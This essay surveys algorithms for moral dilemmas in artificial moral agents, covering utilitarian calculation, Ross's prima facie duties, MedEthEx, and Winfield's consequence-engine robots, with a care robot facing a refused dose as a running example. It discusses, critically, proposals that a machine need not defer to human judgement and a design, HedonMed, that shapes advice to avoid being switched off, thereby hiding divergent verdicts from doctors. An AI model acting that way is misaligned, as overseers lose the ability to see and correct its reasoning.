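# Algorithms for Resolving Moral Dilemmas in Artificial Moral Agents

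## What would it mean for a machine to resolve a moral dilemma by algorithm?

An artificial moral agent is a machine that chooses between acts partly on moral grounds, without a human deciding each case. Care robots and driverless vehicles are the usual examples. Machine ethics, the study of how to build such agents, took shape in the mid-2000s, when computer scientists and philosophers began to write algorithms for moral dilemmas. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps leading from an input to an output. Here the input describes a situation and the output is an act. A moral dilemma is a choice in which strong moral reasons support acts that the agent cannot all perform.

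On those definitions, even a program that chooses an act by tossing a coin resolves a dilemma by algorithm. Researchers in machine ethics also want the act to be right, or at least defensible, and they want the algorithm's steps to bear on why it is right. Whether an algorithm can meet these further requirements depends on the kind of dilemma.

### Conflicts with an answer and conflicts without one

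In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend. The friend, now out of his mind, wants it back. The man ought to return what he borrowed, and he ought to protect people from harm, but the second requirement is plainly stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* classifies this as a conflict but not a genuine dilemma, because one requirement overrides the other. In a genuine dilemma the agent does wrong whatever it does, which can happen only where neither requirement overrides the other. A much-discussed example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and will kill both if she refuses. Ranking moral rules by importance does not help her, because both demands come from the same rule, to save her child.

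The dilemma of Jean-Paul Sartre's student is harder to classify. He must either join the forces fighting Germany or stay with his mother, who has no other comfort. Perhaps one obligation is stronger and he cannot tell which, or perhaps neither is stronger. The difference matters for machines because better information or more careful reasoning may uncover a hidden answer, but a faster computer will not find an answer that does not exist.

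Philosophers disagree about whether genuine dilemmas exist at all, and the best-known argument against them takes three lines. Write O(A) for "the agent ought to do A" and C(A) for "the agent can do A". Suppose that O(A) and O(B) are both true and that the agent cannot do both. Then:

1. O(A and B), because separate obligations add up to a joint one.
2. C(A and B), because "ought" implies "can".
3. Not C(A and B), by the description of the case, which contradicts line 2.

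At least one of these assumptions must be rejected. Bernard Williams gave up the adding-up principle, known as agglomeration, and E. J. Lemmon gave up "ought implies can". Opponents of dilemmas, such as Earl Conee, keep both principles and conclude that genuine dilemmas never occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second argument against dilemmas and describes its premises as harder to reject. If doing B rules out doing A, an obligation to do B implies an obligation not to do A. In a dilemma, A is also obligatory, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden.

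The puzzle is a practical problem for programmers because, in classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. A machine that held both principles as axioms and classified its situation as a genuine dilemma could derive both "notify the doctor" and "do not notify the doctor." Its designer has to either weaken a principle beforehand or take the risk that a genuine dilemma will arise.

Philosophers who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist can reply that Sophie has a single obligation, which is to save one child or the other. This reply is plausible when a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning strangers, since few people think the rescuer does wrong by saving either. It is less convincing when morality seems to forbid every available act, and some philosophers take the guilt that people feel afterwards as a sign that they did wrong.

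A machine also needs some way to recognise a dilemma. Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, propose a test that a program can run. For each available action and each moral value, the program learns a score for how well the action serves the value, and divides it by the score the action would have earned had its effects always been perfect. The user sets a minimum ratio for each value. If the minimums are 80% for one value and 75% for another, an action with ratios of 85% and 80% passes. If no action passes on every value, the situation counts as a dilemma. The test is workable, but it would also count a situation with one value at stake and only poor options, where no values conflict. A user could also make any dilemma disappear by lowering the minimums, though Sophie's predicament would surely remain if she expected less. Tassella and colleagues welcome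 the test's dependence on the user because it keeps a human involved.

### Which machines count as moral agents

Almost any machine has moral effects, so a definition of moral agency has to exclude simple machines such as kettles. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan require that the machine take in its surroundings, make ethical judgements on its own, and act on them in complex and new situations with no human input at the time. They build on the four-level scale in the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

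The lowest level is ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad effects whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design. A cash machine checks the account and pays out the right sum, but nothing in its program represents honesty. Explicit ethical agents identify and process moral information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to think about things).

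Formosa and Ryan reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for explicit and full ethical agents. Since nobody knows whether a machine could be conscious, explicit agents are the practical target, and the early ones work in a single domain such as medicine or war. A pill dispenser that sounds an alarm at the nurses' station after two missed doses is an implicit agent, because its designer did all the moral thinking. A robot that represented the harm of a missed dose and the patient's right to refuse, and compared them, would be an explicit agent. The two might behave identically for months, and Slavkovik (2022) points out in *Automating Moral Reasoning* that one needs access to the program to tell them apart.

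Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, set aside the question of whether something without an inner life can be a moral agent. For them, the engineering problem is to get machines to act as if they were moral agents. Moor defends a similar attitude by analogy with chess programs, which play well without being conscious. Allen and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in the analogy. A good chess program wins games, but no one has an equally clear specification of good moral behaviour.

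### From a moral theory to a procedure

*Artificial morality* (2005) divides approaches to building such agents into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down designer writes a moral theory into the program. For example, the machine might estimate the total good each act would do and choose the act with the highest estimate. A bottom-up designer starts from cases. People label many situations as acceptable or unacceptable, and a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, generalises to new ones. Hybrid designs combine fixed principles with learning. Formosa and Ryan cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin's controller for autonomous weapons, which applies the rules of war as constraints and has a module that can tighten those constraints based on results.

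None of these approaches avoids moral disagreement. The top-down designer has to pick a moral theory, the bottom-up designer has to pick whose judgements to learn from, and the hybrid designer has to do some of both.

The top-down approach makes it especially easy to confuse a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not the agent thinks about it when deciding. A decision procedure is the steps an agent follows to reach a choice. The best procedure for achieving an aim may not involve pursuing it directly. Someone who wants to fall asleep, for example, does better by reading a dull book than by trying to sleep. Similarly, act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone affected, does not imply that anyone should calculate consequences. Calculation takes time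 and tends to miss effects that are not obvious, and people are slow to trust an agent that will break a promise whenever it calculates that doing so is best. A care robot might do more good by following a simple rule, such as never reporting a first refusal. So when a robot acts badly, its designers may have aimed at the wrong thing, or its decision procedure may have been a poor way to achieve their aim.

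A procedure also does not have to be perfect. Moor grants, for the sake of argument, that no algorithm gives exactly the right act in every situation. He replies that people act ethically without one, and that computers often have procedures for finding an acceptable answer even when there is no procedure for finding the best one.

Every procedure, whatever its moral content, needs a list of options, the morally relevant features of each, a way to compare them, and a rule for ties. Slavkovik notes that most computational agents receive the problem and the objectives as data, and often the options and their characteristics too, so that only the evaluation remains. Whoever prepares the data therefore makes many of the moral judgments. For example, a robot cannot choose an option missing from its list, however well it compares the others.

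In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) illustrate the middle parts with an eldercare robot. They score six actions against seven duties, using positive numbers where an action satisfies a duty and negative numbers where it violates one. The table below shows the scores for four of the actions in one situation. The other three duties score zero throughout, and the sums in the last column are not part of their method.

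| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

The robot's principle selects reminding. Simply adding the scores would have left charging, reminding and seeking a task tied, so the choice depends on how the scores are compared as well as on the scores themselves. If a comparison ends in a tie, the program needs a further instruction to pick at random, fall back on a default, or ask a human. It also needs an instruction for cases where the comparison yields no verdict, perhaps because two duties share no common scale.

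### A refused dose of medicine

One small case is enough to show where the procedures differ. A care robot brings a patient a dose of medicine. The patient, an adult who is competent to decide about treatment, refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient again later, or notify a supervisor, typically a doctor. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao for this situation, and Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* lists what the supervisor tells it beforehand:

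- the time at which the patient should take the medicine
- the most harm that could come of missing it, and how long that harm would take to occur
- the most good the patient could expect from it, and how long before that good is lost

The robot's information includes the maximum possible harm but not its probability, so a procedure that multiplies the two would be missing a figure. It also omits the reason for the patient's refusal, which could be nausea, a mistake about the drug, or a considered decision to stop treatment. Finally, it assumes that the patient is competent.

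Accepting the refusal respects the patient's autonomy, the right to make decisions about one's own life, but it may let harm happen. Another reminder imposes little on the patient, although a fifth in one afternoon is closer to nagging, and the harm may begin while the robot waits. Notifying brings in someone who can find out what is wrong, but it bypasses the patient.

If the patient refuses a vitamin pill, there is no real dilemma, and the robot should let the matter drop. If missing a dose could kill the patient within hours, many people would want a doctor to know at once, though even then medical ethics gives great weight to a competent adult's refusal. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two. The Andersons argue in Scientific American that machines should not decide alone in situations where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. That seems prudent, but Allen and colleagues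 ask whether a machine that hands over to humans whenever all its options might cause harm is autonomous enough to be useful. The medicine case is harder still because handing over is itself one of the options in dispute.

*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone. The paper's co-authors include the chief executive of ElliQ's manufacturer. The robot keeps track of its user's medicines and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. Washington State began paying for it in 2026 through Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Under the manufacturer's code of ethics, the user's wishes guide every interaction, and the robot should always act in the user's best interest. These two commitments can conflict when a user refuses a dose of medicine.

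### Reliability, predictability and safety

Advocates of moral algorithms expect them to make machines more reliable, more predictable and safer. These are separate claims that still need to be tested, and evidence for one may not support another.

Reliability is how often an agent picks the act judged right across repeated and varied cases. The Andersons base their case for it largely on human failings, since people get carried away by emotion and favour those close to them, while a machine could be impartial. Predictability is how well an informed observer can tell in advance what the agent will do. Explicit rules ought to help, although Allen and colleagues observe that engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation, partly because separate teams build its components. Safety is a low chance of serious harm, whether from error, misuse or tampering. The argument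 for safety is that a machine must take possible harms into account to avoid them.

A robot that notified the supervisor after every refusal would be perfectly predictable, but it would be wrong to do so whenever a patient refused only a vitamin pill. A robot that handled ninety-nine refusals in a hundred correctly would be reliable, but hardly safe if the hundredth patient died from missing the dose, or if a relative could stop it from notifying the supervisor by editing the harm figure. Reliability also presupposes that some act is right. In a genuine dilemma no act is fully right, so reliability cannot be measured, although an observer could still predict the robot's choice and measure the harm it did.

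## Can a machine settle dilemmas by calculating which act does the most good?

The simplest proposal is to give the machine a single duty, beneficence, which means doing good for others. A promise or a patient's refusal of treatment then matters only through its effects on people's well-being. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who described ethics as a kind of moral arithmetic. In his theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, pleasure is the only good, displeasure is the only bad, and everyone's pleasure and displeasure count equally.

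Michael and Susan Anderson wrote the theory down as an algorithm. For each possible act, the program takes every person the act would affect and multiplies three estimates: the intensity of that person's pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from +2 to −2, its duration, for example in days, and its probability. It then adds up the results:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

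The program repeats the sum for every act and picks the one with the highest total. If two acts tie for the highest total, both are right under the theory.

The Andersons' working program, JEREMY, is cruder. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, the user describes each act, names the people it affects, and chooses from five levels of pleasure and three levels of likelihood. JEREMY converts the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and ignores duration. The user must therefore enter a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster as 0.2 or leave it out.

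### The refused dose in numbers

The care robot from the medicine case can accept the refusal, remind the patient later, or notify the doctor. Suppose that missing the dose has probability *p* of causing two days of severe pain (intensity −2). A later reminder halves that probability, because the patient sometimes relents, and a call from the doctor cuts it to a quarter of *p*. The reminder also irritates the patient mildly for about five hours, or 0.2 days. Notifying the doctor has a 90% chance of irritating the patient for half a day, and it gives the doctor a couple of tiresome hours. These figures are illustrative. Since one act can affect the patient in two ways, the table has a separate product for each effect.

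| Act | Pain | Patient's irritation | Doctor's trouble | Total if *p* = 30% | Total if *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −4*p* | 0 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.60 |
| Remind | −2*p* | −0.20 | 0 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Notify | −*p* | −0.45 | −0.10 | −0.85 | −0.95 |

The robot should accept the refusal if the risk is below 10%, remind the patient if it is between 10% and 35%, and notify the doctor if it is higher. At 35%, the totals for reminding and notifying are equal. Few doctors could say with confidence whether a risk was 30% or 40%, and the Andersons' own robot receives no probability.

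A utilitarian can fairly answer that mistakes near the changeover do little harm. If the true risk is 40% and the robot only reminds the patient, the loss is 0.05 units. Larger errors matter more. A robot that estimated the risk at 5% when it was really 80% would accept the refusal, resulting in 3.20 units of harm, when notifying would have resulted in 1.35. This answer helps with reliability more than with predictability, since an observer who does not know the robot's estimate cannot tell what it will do.

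Better estimates would not help with another kind of case. Anderson and colleagues describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although it would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. They hold that a health worker must accept his decision because it is fully autonomous and concerns his own body. But suppose the infection has an 80% chance of killing him, and he would otherwise enjoy ten more mildly pleasant years. The expected loss from refusing treatment is 1 × 3,650 × 0.8 = 2,920 units. Another attempt at persuasion with even a 1% chance of success is worth about 29 units, while a full week of severe distress at the pressure subtracts only 14, so by this calculation the robot should keep pressing him.

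### Why a single rule appeals to designers

Anderson and colleagues say a moral theory for machines should be consistent, give an answer in every dilemma, be practical to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They judge that hedonistic act utilitarianism meets all but the last of these criteria. They also think an ideal version of JEREMY might follow the theory better than a person could, because people tend to guess at the total net pleasure and overlook some options, while an impartial program could do the arithmetic exactly and consider every option.

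These are real advantages, but each depends on what goes into the program. Exact arithmetic does not correct a bad estimate, and a program is impartial only among the people on its list. The claim about options needs a mechanism, and Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe one in *An architecture for ethical robots*. They add an "ethical layer" to a robot's ordinary control system. One module generates possible actions, another predicts their outcomes, and a third scores those outcomes. If no action scores well enough, the scoring module can trigger a search for more. For example, if opening a door would hit someone, the robot might find the option of warning the person first. In the medicine case, such a search might find the option of asking the patient what is wrong, which is missing from the table and may well be better than any option in it.

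Other writers propose beneficence as a machine's foundation for different reasons. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that if a machine has several duties, they will sometimes conflict and leave it without an instruction. It might then stop or carry on as if nothing were wrong, and either could be disastrous without human supervision. A machine with one rule always gets a verdict, and Della Foresta expects its behaviour to be consistent and therefore predictable. He replies to the objection that such a machine would have to know everything by saying that it only has to do as well as a human being. He adds that it can use shortcuts, such as concentrating on its immediate surroundings and heavily discounting the distant future. However, a machine that discounts distant people is no longer impartial.

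Lucas and Comstock (2015) argue in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* that human beings have one overriding duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare (settle for an option that is good enough), and that machines have the same duties as human beings. They consider whether machines might have an extra duty to defer to human judgement, but reject it because human judgement is prone to prejudice. That rejection seems hasty, because machines also make mistakes and a duty to defer would give people a chance to catch them.

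Lucas and Comstock give more attention to the objection that moral goods cannot be expressed as numbers. For example, a guest who arrives fifteen minutes late to a friend's wedding and offers fifteen dollars in compensation has misunderstood friendship. They reply that patients who balk when asked to rate their pain from 1 to 10 usually do settle on a number. They add that any machine ethics has to turn values into numbers somehow, so the difficulty is not unique to utilitarians.

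Their standard of "good enough" causes more trouble. An act passes if it makes some people happier and nobody unhappy. In a dilemma, every act leaves somebody worse off, so on a strict reading no act would pass. In their own example, a doctor leaves Paul in tolerable pain so that Peter can have the medication he needs to survive. This act would fail the test because Paul is left in pain. By the end of the paper, they describe the machine's duty as producing the greatest good, which is the same as the Andersons' rule.

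Engineers also have a practical reason to favor calculation. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, an article on the robotics news site Robohub, the roboticist Alan Winfield observes that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* makes a similar point about AI research, where designers already specify an agent's goals by assigning values to states of the world. Convenience does not make a theory true, and Lucas and Comstock say they would regard it only as a bonus.

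### Robots that predict harm

JEREMY can handle a tie by showing the user both acts, but a robot that has to move in one direction or another doesn't have that option. Winfield's experiments show how badly a tie can turn out in that case.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used a simplified version of the calculation, based only on danger, in a small wheeled robot. They gave the robot a simulator called a consequence engine, which contains models of the world, the robot and others nearby, along with a copy of the robot's control program. Every half second, the engine predicts the outcomes of about 30 possible next actions. As Robohub explains, it runs alongside the ordinary controller and blocks actions with bad predicted outcomes, rather than steering the robot itself.

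The scoring, which Winfield (2025) sets out in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, runs from 0 for completely safe to 10 for very dangerous. A collision scores 4. The engine scores each action for the robot and for the human, and a short rule uses the scores:

- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, allow the actions that are safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, choose the action whose outcome is least dangerous for the human.

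If a person is walking towards a hole and the robot stands still, the robot stays safe but the person falls. If the robot moves into the person's path, it risks a collision, but a collision, scored 4, is better than a fall. The rule resembles the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

The team tested the rule with a second robot standing in for the human and a marked patch of floor for the hole. In the first trial, the ethical robot was alone and steered round the hole to its goal. In the second, the stand-in headed straight for the hole, and the ethical robot left its route and cut it off on every run. The stand-in's own obstacle avoidance turned it away, so the robots didn't need to collide.

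For the third trial the team added another stand-in human, also heading for the hole, and timed things so that the robot would notice both at about the same moment. They deliberately gave it no rule about whom to save. They thought that ethicists should decide such a rule, and they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

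| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Saved one | 16 |
| Saved both | 3 |
| Saved neither | 14 |

In total the robot saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. In 14 trials it saved neither, although it had time to save one. Videos showed it setting off towards one stand-in and then turning towards the other. Winfield attributes this dithering to the engine running continuously, which let the robot change its decision every half second. When two people are in nearly equal danger, a slight change in their positions can reverse the ranking.

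The fault lay in the decision procedure rather than the moral aim, since saving either one would have been defensible. Each half-second choice followed the rule, but the engine compared next moves instead of whole rescues, so it never accounted for the time wasted by turning back.

A reader's comment on Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, points to a remedy in one of Asimov's own novels, in which robots break an exact tie at random and then stick to the choice. Sticking to the choice matters more than making it at random, since a robot that chose again at random every half second would dither just as much. A better rule would let the robot switch only when the other rescue becomes better by a clear margin, so that it could still respond if, say, the first person stopped walking. If the robot had saved one stand-in in each of the 14 failed runs, the total saved would have risen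 from 22 to 36.

The experiment also shows why a perfect score should be read with caution. The experimenters told the robot where the hole was, and the stand-ins only drove forward. Even in this simple world, the robot went from succeeding on every run to failing completely on 42% of them when the experimenters added one more stand-in.

### Should a machine calculate every time?

Utilitarians usually advise following sound rules instead of calculating which act does the most good, but that advice is meant for human beings. Tyler Cook argues in *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* that the right procedure depends on an agent's capacities, so some machines should use procedures that would be wrong for humans. Cook thinks this affects puzzles such as the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who aim directly at happiness tend not to find it. A machine without human psychology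 may not have this problem.

A machine's advantages over people remove only part of the case for following rules instead of calculating. If people should avoid calculating because they tire or favour their own children, those reasons do not apply to a machine that does neither. Other reasons concern the people around the agent. A patient may not confide in a robot that will keep a secret only while doing so does the most good, even if it calculates accurately. Patients could also learn to exaggerate their distress to change the result. Myers and Everett (2025) report in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people distrust artificial moral advisors that calculate this way.

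Two designs try to combine rules with calculation, drawing on the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person with full information and plenty of time works out which act has the best consequences. At the everyday level, the person relies on rules that usually lead to good results.

Lucas and Comstock's imagined medical robot, HedonMed, starts by calculating which act does the most good. If it lacks the time or information to finish, it follows an everyday rule but keeps calculating, and the final answer replaces the rule. The philosopher William Bauer's two-level utilitarian agent instead starts with rules for ordinary cases. It calculates only when the rules do not settle what to do and it has enough time and information, then stores the result as a new rule for similar cases.

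Suppose both robots have the rule "accept a first refusal unless the missed dose could be fatal", and the risk of pain in the earlier table is 40%. Bauer's robot accepts the refusal because the rule covers the case. HedonMed accepts it for now and notifies the doctor after finishing its calculation. Now suppose a patient refuses because today's tablets are a different colour, and no rule covers that. Bauer's robot calculates what to do, perhaps finds that checking with the pharmacist is best, and does the same next time.

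Bauer's design is easier to predict in familiar situations, since anyone who has read the rules can tell what it will do. Its weakness is how it learns. A bad estimate in one unusual case becomes a lasting rule, and two initially identical robots may end up with different rules because they encountered different patients. In *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA*, Serafimova (2022) raises a more general worry, which she traces to the complicated relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning.

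The philosopher Brad Hooker has objected to two-level theories on the grounds that people lose confidence in rules if a calculation can settle conflicts between them. Bauer at first replied that confidence does not matter for machines. That may be true of the robot, but the patient's confidence in the rules still matters. Bauer has since suggested that people might trust the rules more if they knew a calculation could resolve conflicts. Experiments could test this.

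Doctors would stop using HedonMed if its advice appalled them, so Lucas and Comstock have it include the doctors' likely reaction in its calculations. If a verdict would lead everyone to agree to switch the machine off, that is a decisive reason not to give it. This would keep the advice acceptable, but it would also hide from doctors the cases in which the machine's conclusions differ most from theirs, which are the cases they would most need to see.

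### One person sacrificed for many

Della Foresta supports his view with a traffic example that critics could just as well use against it. Two driverless cars that can communicate are travelling side by side on a crowded motorway, one carrying five people and the other carrying one. A third vehicle veers towards the car with five. Whether that car brakes, accelerates or does nothing, more than five people are likely to be harmed. But if the car with one occupant drives itself off the road, the other can swerve into the empty lane. Della Foresta concludes that the cars are morally obliged to do this.

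The formula does not account for the fact that the lone passenger was not in the third vehicle's path and that her own car sacrifices her. If each death counts as a loss of 10,000 days of mild pleasure, the totals are −50,000 for five deaths and −10,000 for one, whether the car causes a death or fails to prevent it. Anderson and colleagues raise the same objection with a case in which the theory permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They report that most ethicists regard such killing as wrong.

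One reply is to count more consequences. If passengers knew that their cars might sacrifice them by driving off the road, fewer would use driverless cars, and more people might die in ordinary crashes. A full calculation could therefore favour cars that protect their occupants. This is a serious argument, but it depends on people finding out. If one sacrifice could be passed off as an accident, trust would not suffer and the calculation would again favour the sacrifice.

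Bauer's design offers another possible answer to the objection, since its stock of rules could include one against killing. If that rule covers the motorway case, the car protects its passenger and lets the five come to harm, even though the utilitarian calculation favours saving them. If the case counts as unusual, the car follows the calculation and the passenger dies. The objection therefore still applies to the choice of where the rule stops, which the designer has to make beforehand.

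Lucas and Comstock hold that conflict with an intuition is not enough to reject a theory, and that an act that breaks common moral rules can be right if the reasoning behind it is sound. HedonMed would override a patient's autonomy when welfare required it, but they expect this to be rare because a sense of control is itself a large part of a good life. They leave aside how far a machine should defer to a patient's religious views, which is the issue in the antibiotic case.

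This position is consistent, but it assumes full information and enough time, and a car about to crash has neither. The lone passenger is almost certain to be harmed once her car leaves the road, but whether this saves the five depends on how several vehicles move, which the car can only predict. Even a convinced utilitarian therefore has reason to forbid a machine from making such sacrifices unless its predictions are very good.

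A machine built on duties would not necessarily be safe either. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that such machines might pose distinctive risks.

### What the sum leaves out or leaves open

The formula counts only an act's future effects, so it leaves out what people deserve, which depends on the past. Suppose that two residents of a care home want the robot's help at the same moment. One spent the morning looking after a sick neighbour, and the other stole that neighbour's tablets. If help would please them equally, the formula gives their claims equal weight.

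The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to show that justice is part of utility. Along those lines, a utilitarian can say that rewarding helpful people encourages more help, but this works only if somebody notices the reward. A designer could instead give extra weight to the pleasure of people who deserve it. That weighting fits badly with Della Foresta's definition of consequentialism, which requires ranking outcomes without appealing to right action. What people deserve often depends on whether they have acted rightly, so the definition would have to change.

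Designers who agree to maximise the good must still decide whose welfare counts and how to add it up. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) point out in *Which consequentialism?* that consequentialist theories have many such "free variables", on which people's intuitions conflict. LessWrong's *Moral divergence* uses its title as the name for the resulting disagreement among scholars.

Changing one setting can change what the robot should do about the refused dose. Some philosophers think that severe suffering deserves extra weight. If the robot counts severe pain double and changes nothing else, the totals at a 30% risk become −2.40 for accepting, −1.40 for reminding and −1.15 for notifying. The robot should now notify the doctor instead of reminding the patient. No fact about the patient has changed, and the designer could not use a medical test to find out which weighting is correct.

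What counts as good is also an open question. Reducing Suffering recommends counting fulfilled preferences instead of pleasure, and giving beings moral standing by degrees. If preferences count, the religious patient's wish to go without antibiotics could outweigh the ten years of pleasure that decided the earlier calculation. Designers must also choose between total and average welfare. Both measures rank acts the same way on a hospital ward, where the robot's acts do not change the number of people. They can differ when a policy changes the size of the population. Adding 50 people with a welfare of 6 each to a population of 100 with a welfare of 10 each raises the total from 1,000 to 1,300 but lowers the average from 10 to about 8.7.

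Utilitarians can reply that rival theories also have settings to choose, since a machine with several duties needs some way to weigh them. That is true, but it gives up much of the simplicity claimed for utilitarianism. A single rule yields a definite verdict only after somebody has set the variables, and two honest programmers could set them differently.

Shulman and colleagues also compare human-level machines built to implement a moral theory with people who hold the same theory. A person who professes utilitarianism usually keeps ordinary habits and inhibitions, which may stop them from acting on a monstrous result. A machine has such inhibitions only if training or programming supplies them. Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics will have to draw on moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements.

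In Scientific American, the Andersons argue from the utilitarian calculation that a plausible moral theory can, in principle, be computed, though they concede that utilitarianism has trouble accounting for justice. They later treated beneficence as one duty among several, but still used intensity, duration and the number of people affected to measure how far an act satisfies or violates each duty.

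## What should a machine do when beneficence conflicts with other duties?

A designer who finds the utilitarian sum too simple can keep beneficence and put other duties beside it. The philosopher W. D. Ross drew up the best-known list in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He called the items prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. Anderson and colleagues summarise his seven duties:

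- fidelity: keep promises and agreements
- reparation: make amends for wrongs you have done
- gratitude: return favours
- justice: treat people as they deserve
- beneficence: bring about the most good
- non-maleficence: cause the least harm
- self-improvement: develop your own abilities

Several of Ross's duties depend on the past, so a care-home resident who nursed a sick neighbour has a better claim to a robot's help than one who stole tablets. Ross also treats the duty to avoid harm as stronger than the duty to do good, which fits the common view that it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

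Ross's list of duties has no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, imagine someone who has promised to clean out her parents' gutters today. As she is leaving, a friend whose car has broken down phones to ask for a lift, and she owes this friend a favour. She has a duty of fidelity to her parents, a duty of gratitude to her friend, and a duty of beneficence to both. Ross's only advice is to use intuition. Anderson and Anderson object that people may have no intuition about a case, or may disagree, and that they tend to stress whichever duty suits them. Ross's advice also doesn't help a programmer, because a machine has no intuition.

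Medical ethics has a shorter list with the same gap. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress propose four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. A patient's decision is fully autonomous only if he understands his condition and the probable consequences of refusing treatment, and if the decision is not driven by outside pressure (such as lack of money) or internal causes (such as pain or irrational fear).

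### A rule learned from four patients

The Andersons' solution is to have experts judge particular cases and let a program work out a rule that fits the judgements. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested that people refine moral principles by going back and forth between principles and cases until the two agree.

The program MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health worker recommended. She can accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. Justice plays no part, which leaves the duties of autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. An expert scores each act on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, while accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. The harm at stake and the lost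 benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

The program learned from only four of them. Each number in the table is the score for accepting minus the score for trying again.

| Refusal | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
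| Drug that might ease a virus, because of a false rumour | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, by a man convinced he has no cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

MedEthEx derived a principle from these cases. The health worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit. Otherwise she should accept the decision. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought. The principle gives harm more weight than lost benefit, as Ross did. It also protects the religious patient, whom the health worker would have kept pressing under the utilitarian calculation.

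A simple sum of the duties with fixed weights cannot give the right answer for both the religious patient and the cancer patient in the table. Let N, B and A be positive weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Accepting the religious patient's refusal is right only if 3A is greater than 4N + 4B. Trying again with the cancer patient is right only if 2N + 2B is greater than 2A, so A must be smaller than N + B. But then 3A is smaller than 3N + 3B, and the first condition fails. Anderson and colleagues therefore used inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples.

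The trouble with weights comes partly from the scoring scale. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 2 for non-maleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. The choice of scale is more than technical, because it determines how much a considered refusal can outweigh.

Anderson and Anderson report that the principle gives the correct answer in the other 14 cases. This is not very surprising, because 12 of those answers follow from the four examples by common sense. The religious patient stands to lose as much as the scale allows. If accepting his refusal is right, then accepting is also right in the eight other cases where a fully autonomous patient loses less. Similar reasoning from the false rumour example settles one more case, and reasoning from the cancer patient example settles three. The program had to extrapolate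 only in the last two cases, where a refusal that is not fully autonomous would allow harm but involve no loss of benefit.

The result therefore depended heavily on the people who picked the examples. They could pick suitable ones because the problem was small. Three duties, with differences from −4 to +4, allow 729 combinations of scores, most of which cannot arise in this dilemma. All seven of Ross's duties would allow nearly 4.8 million, and choosing four, or even forty, suitable examples would be much harder.

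### Building a principle case by case

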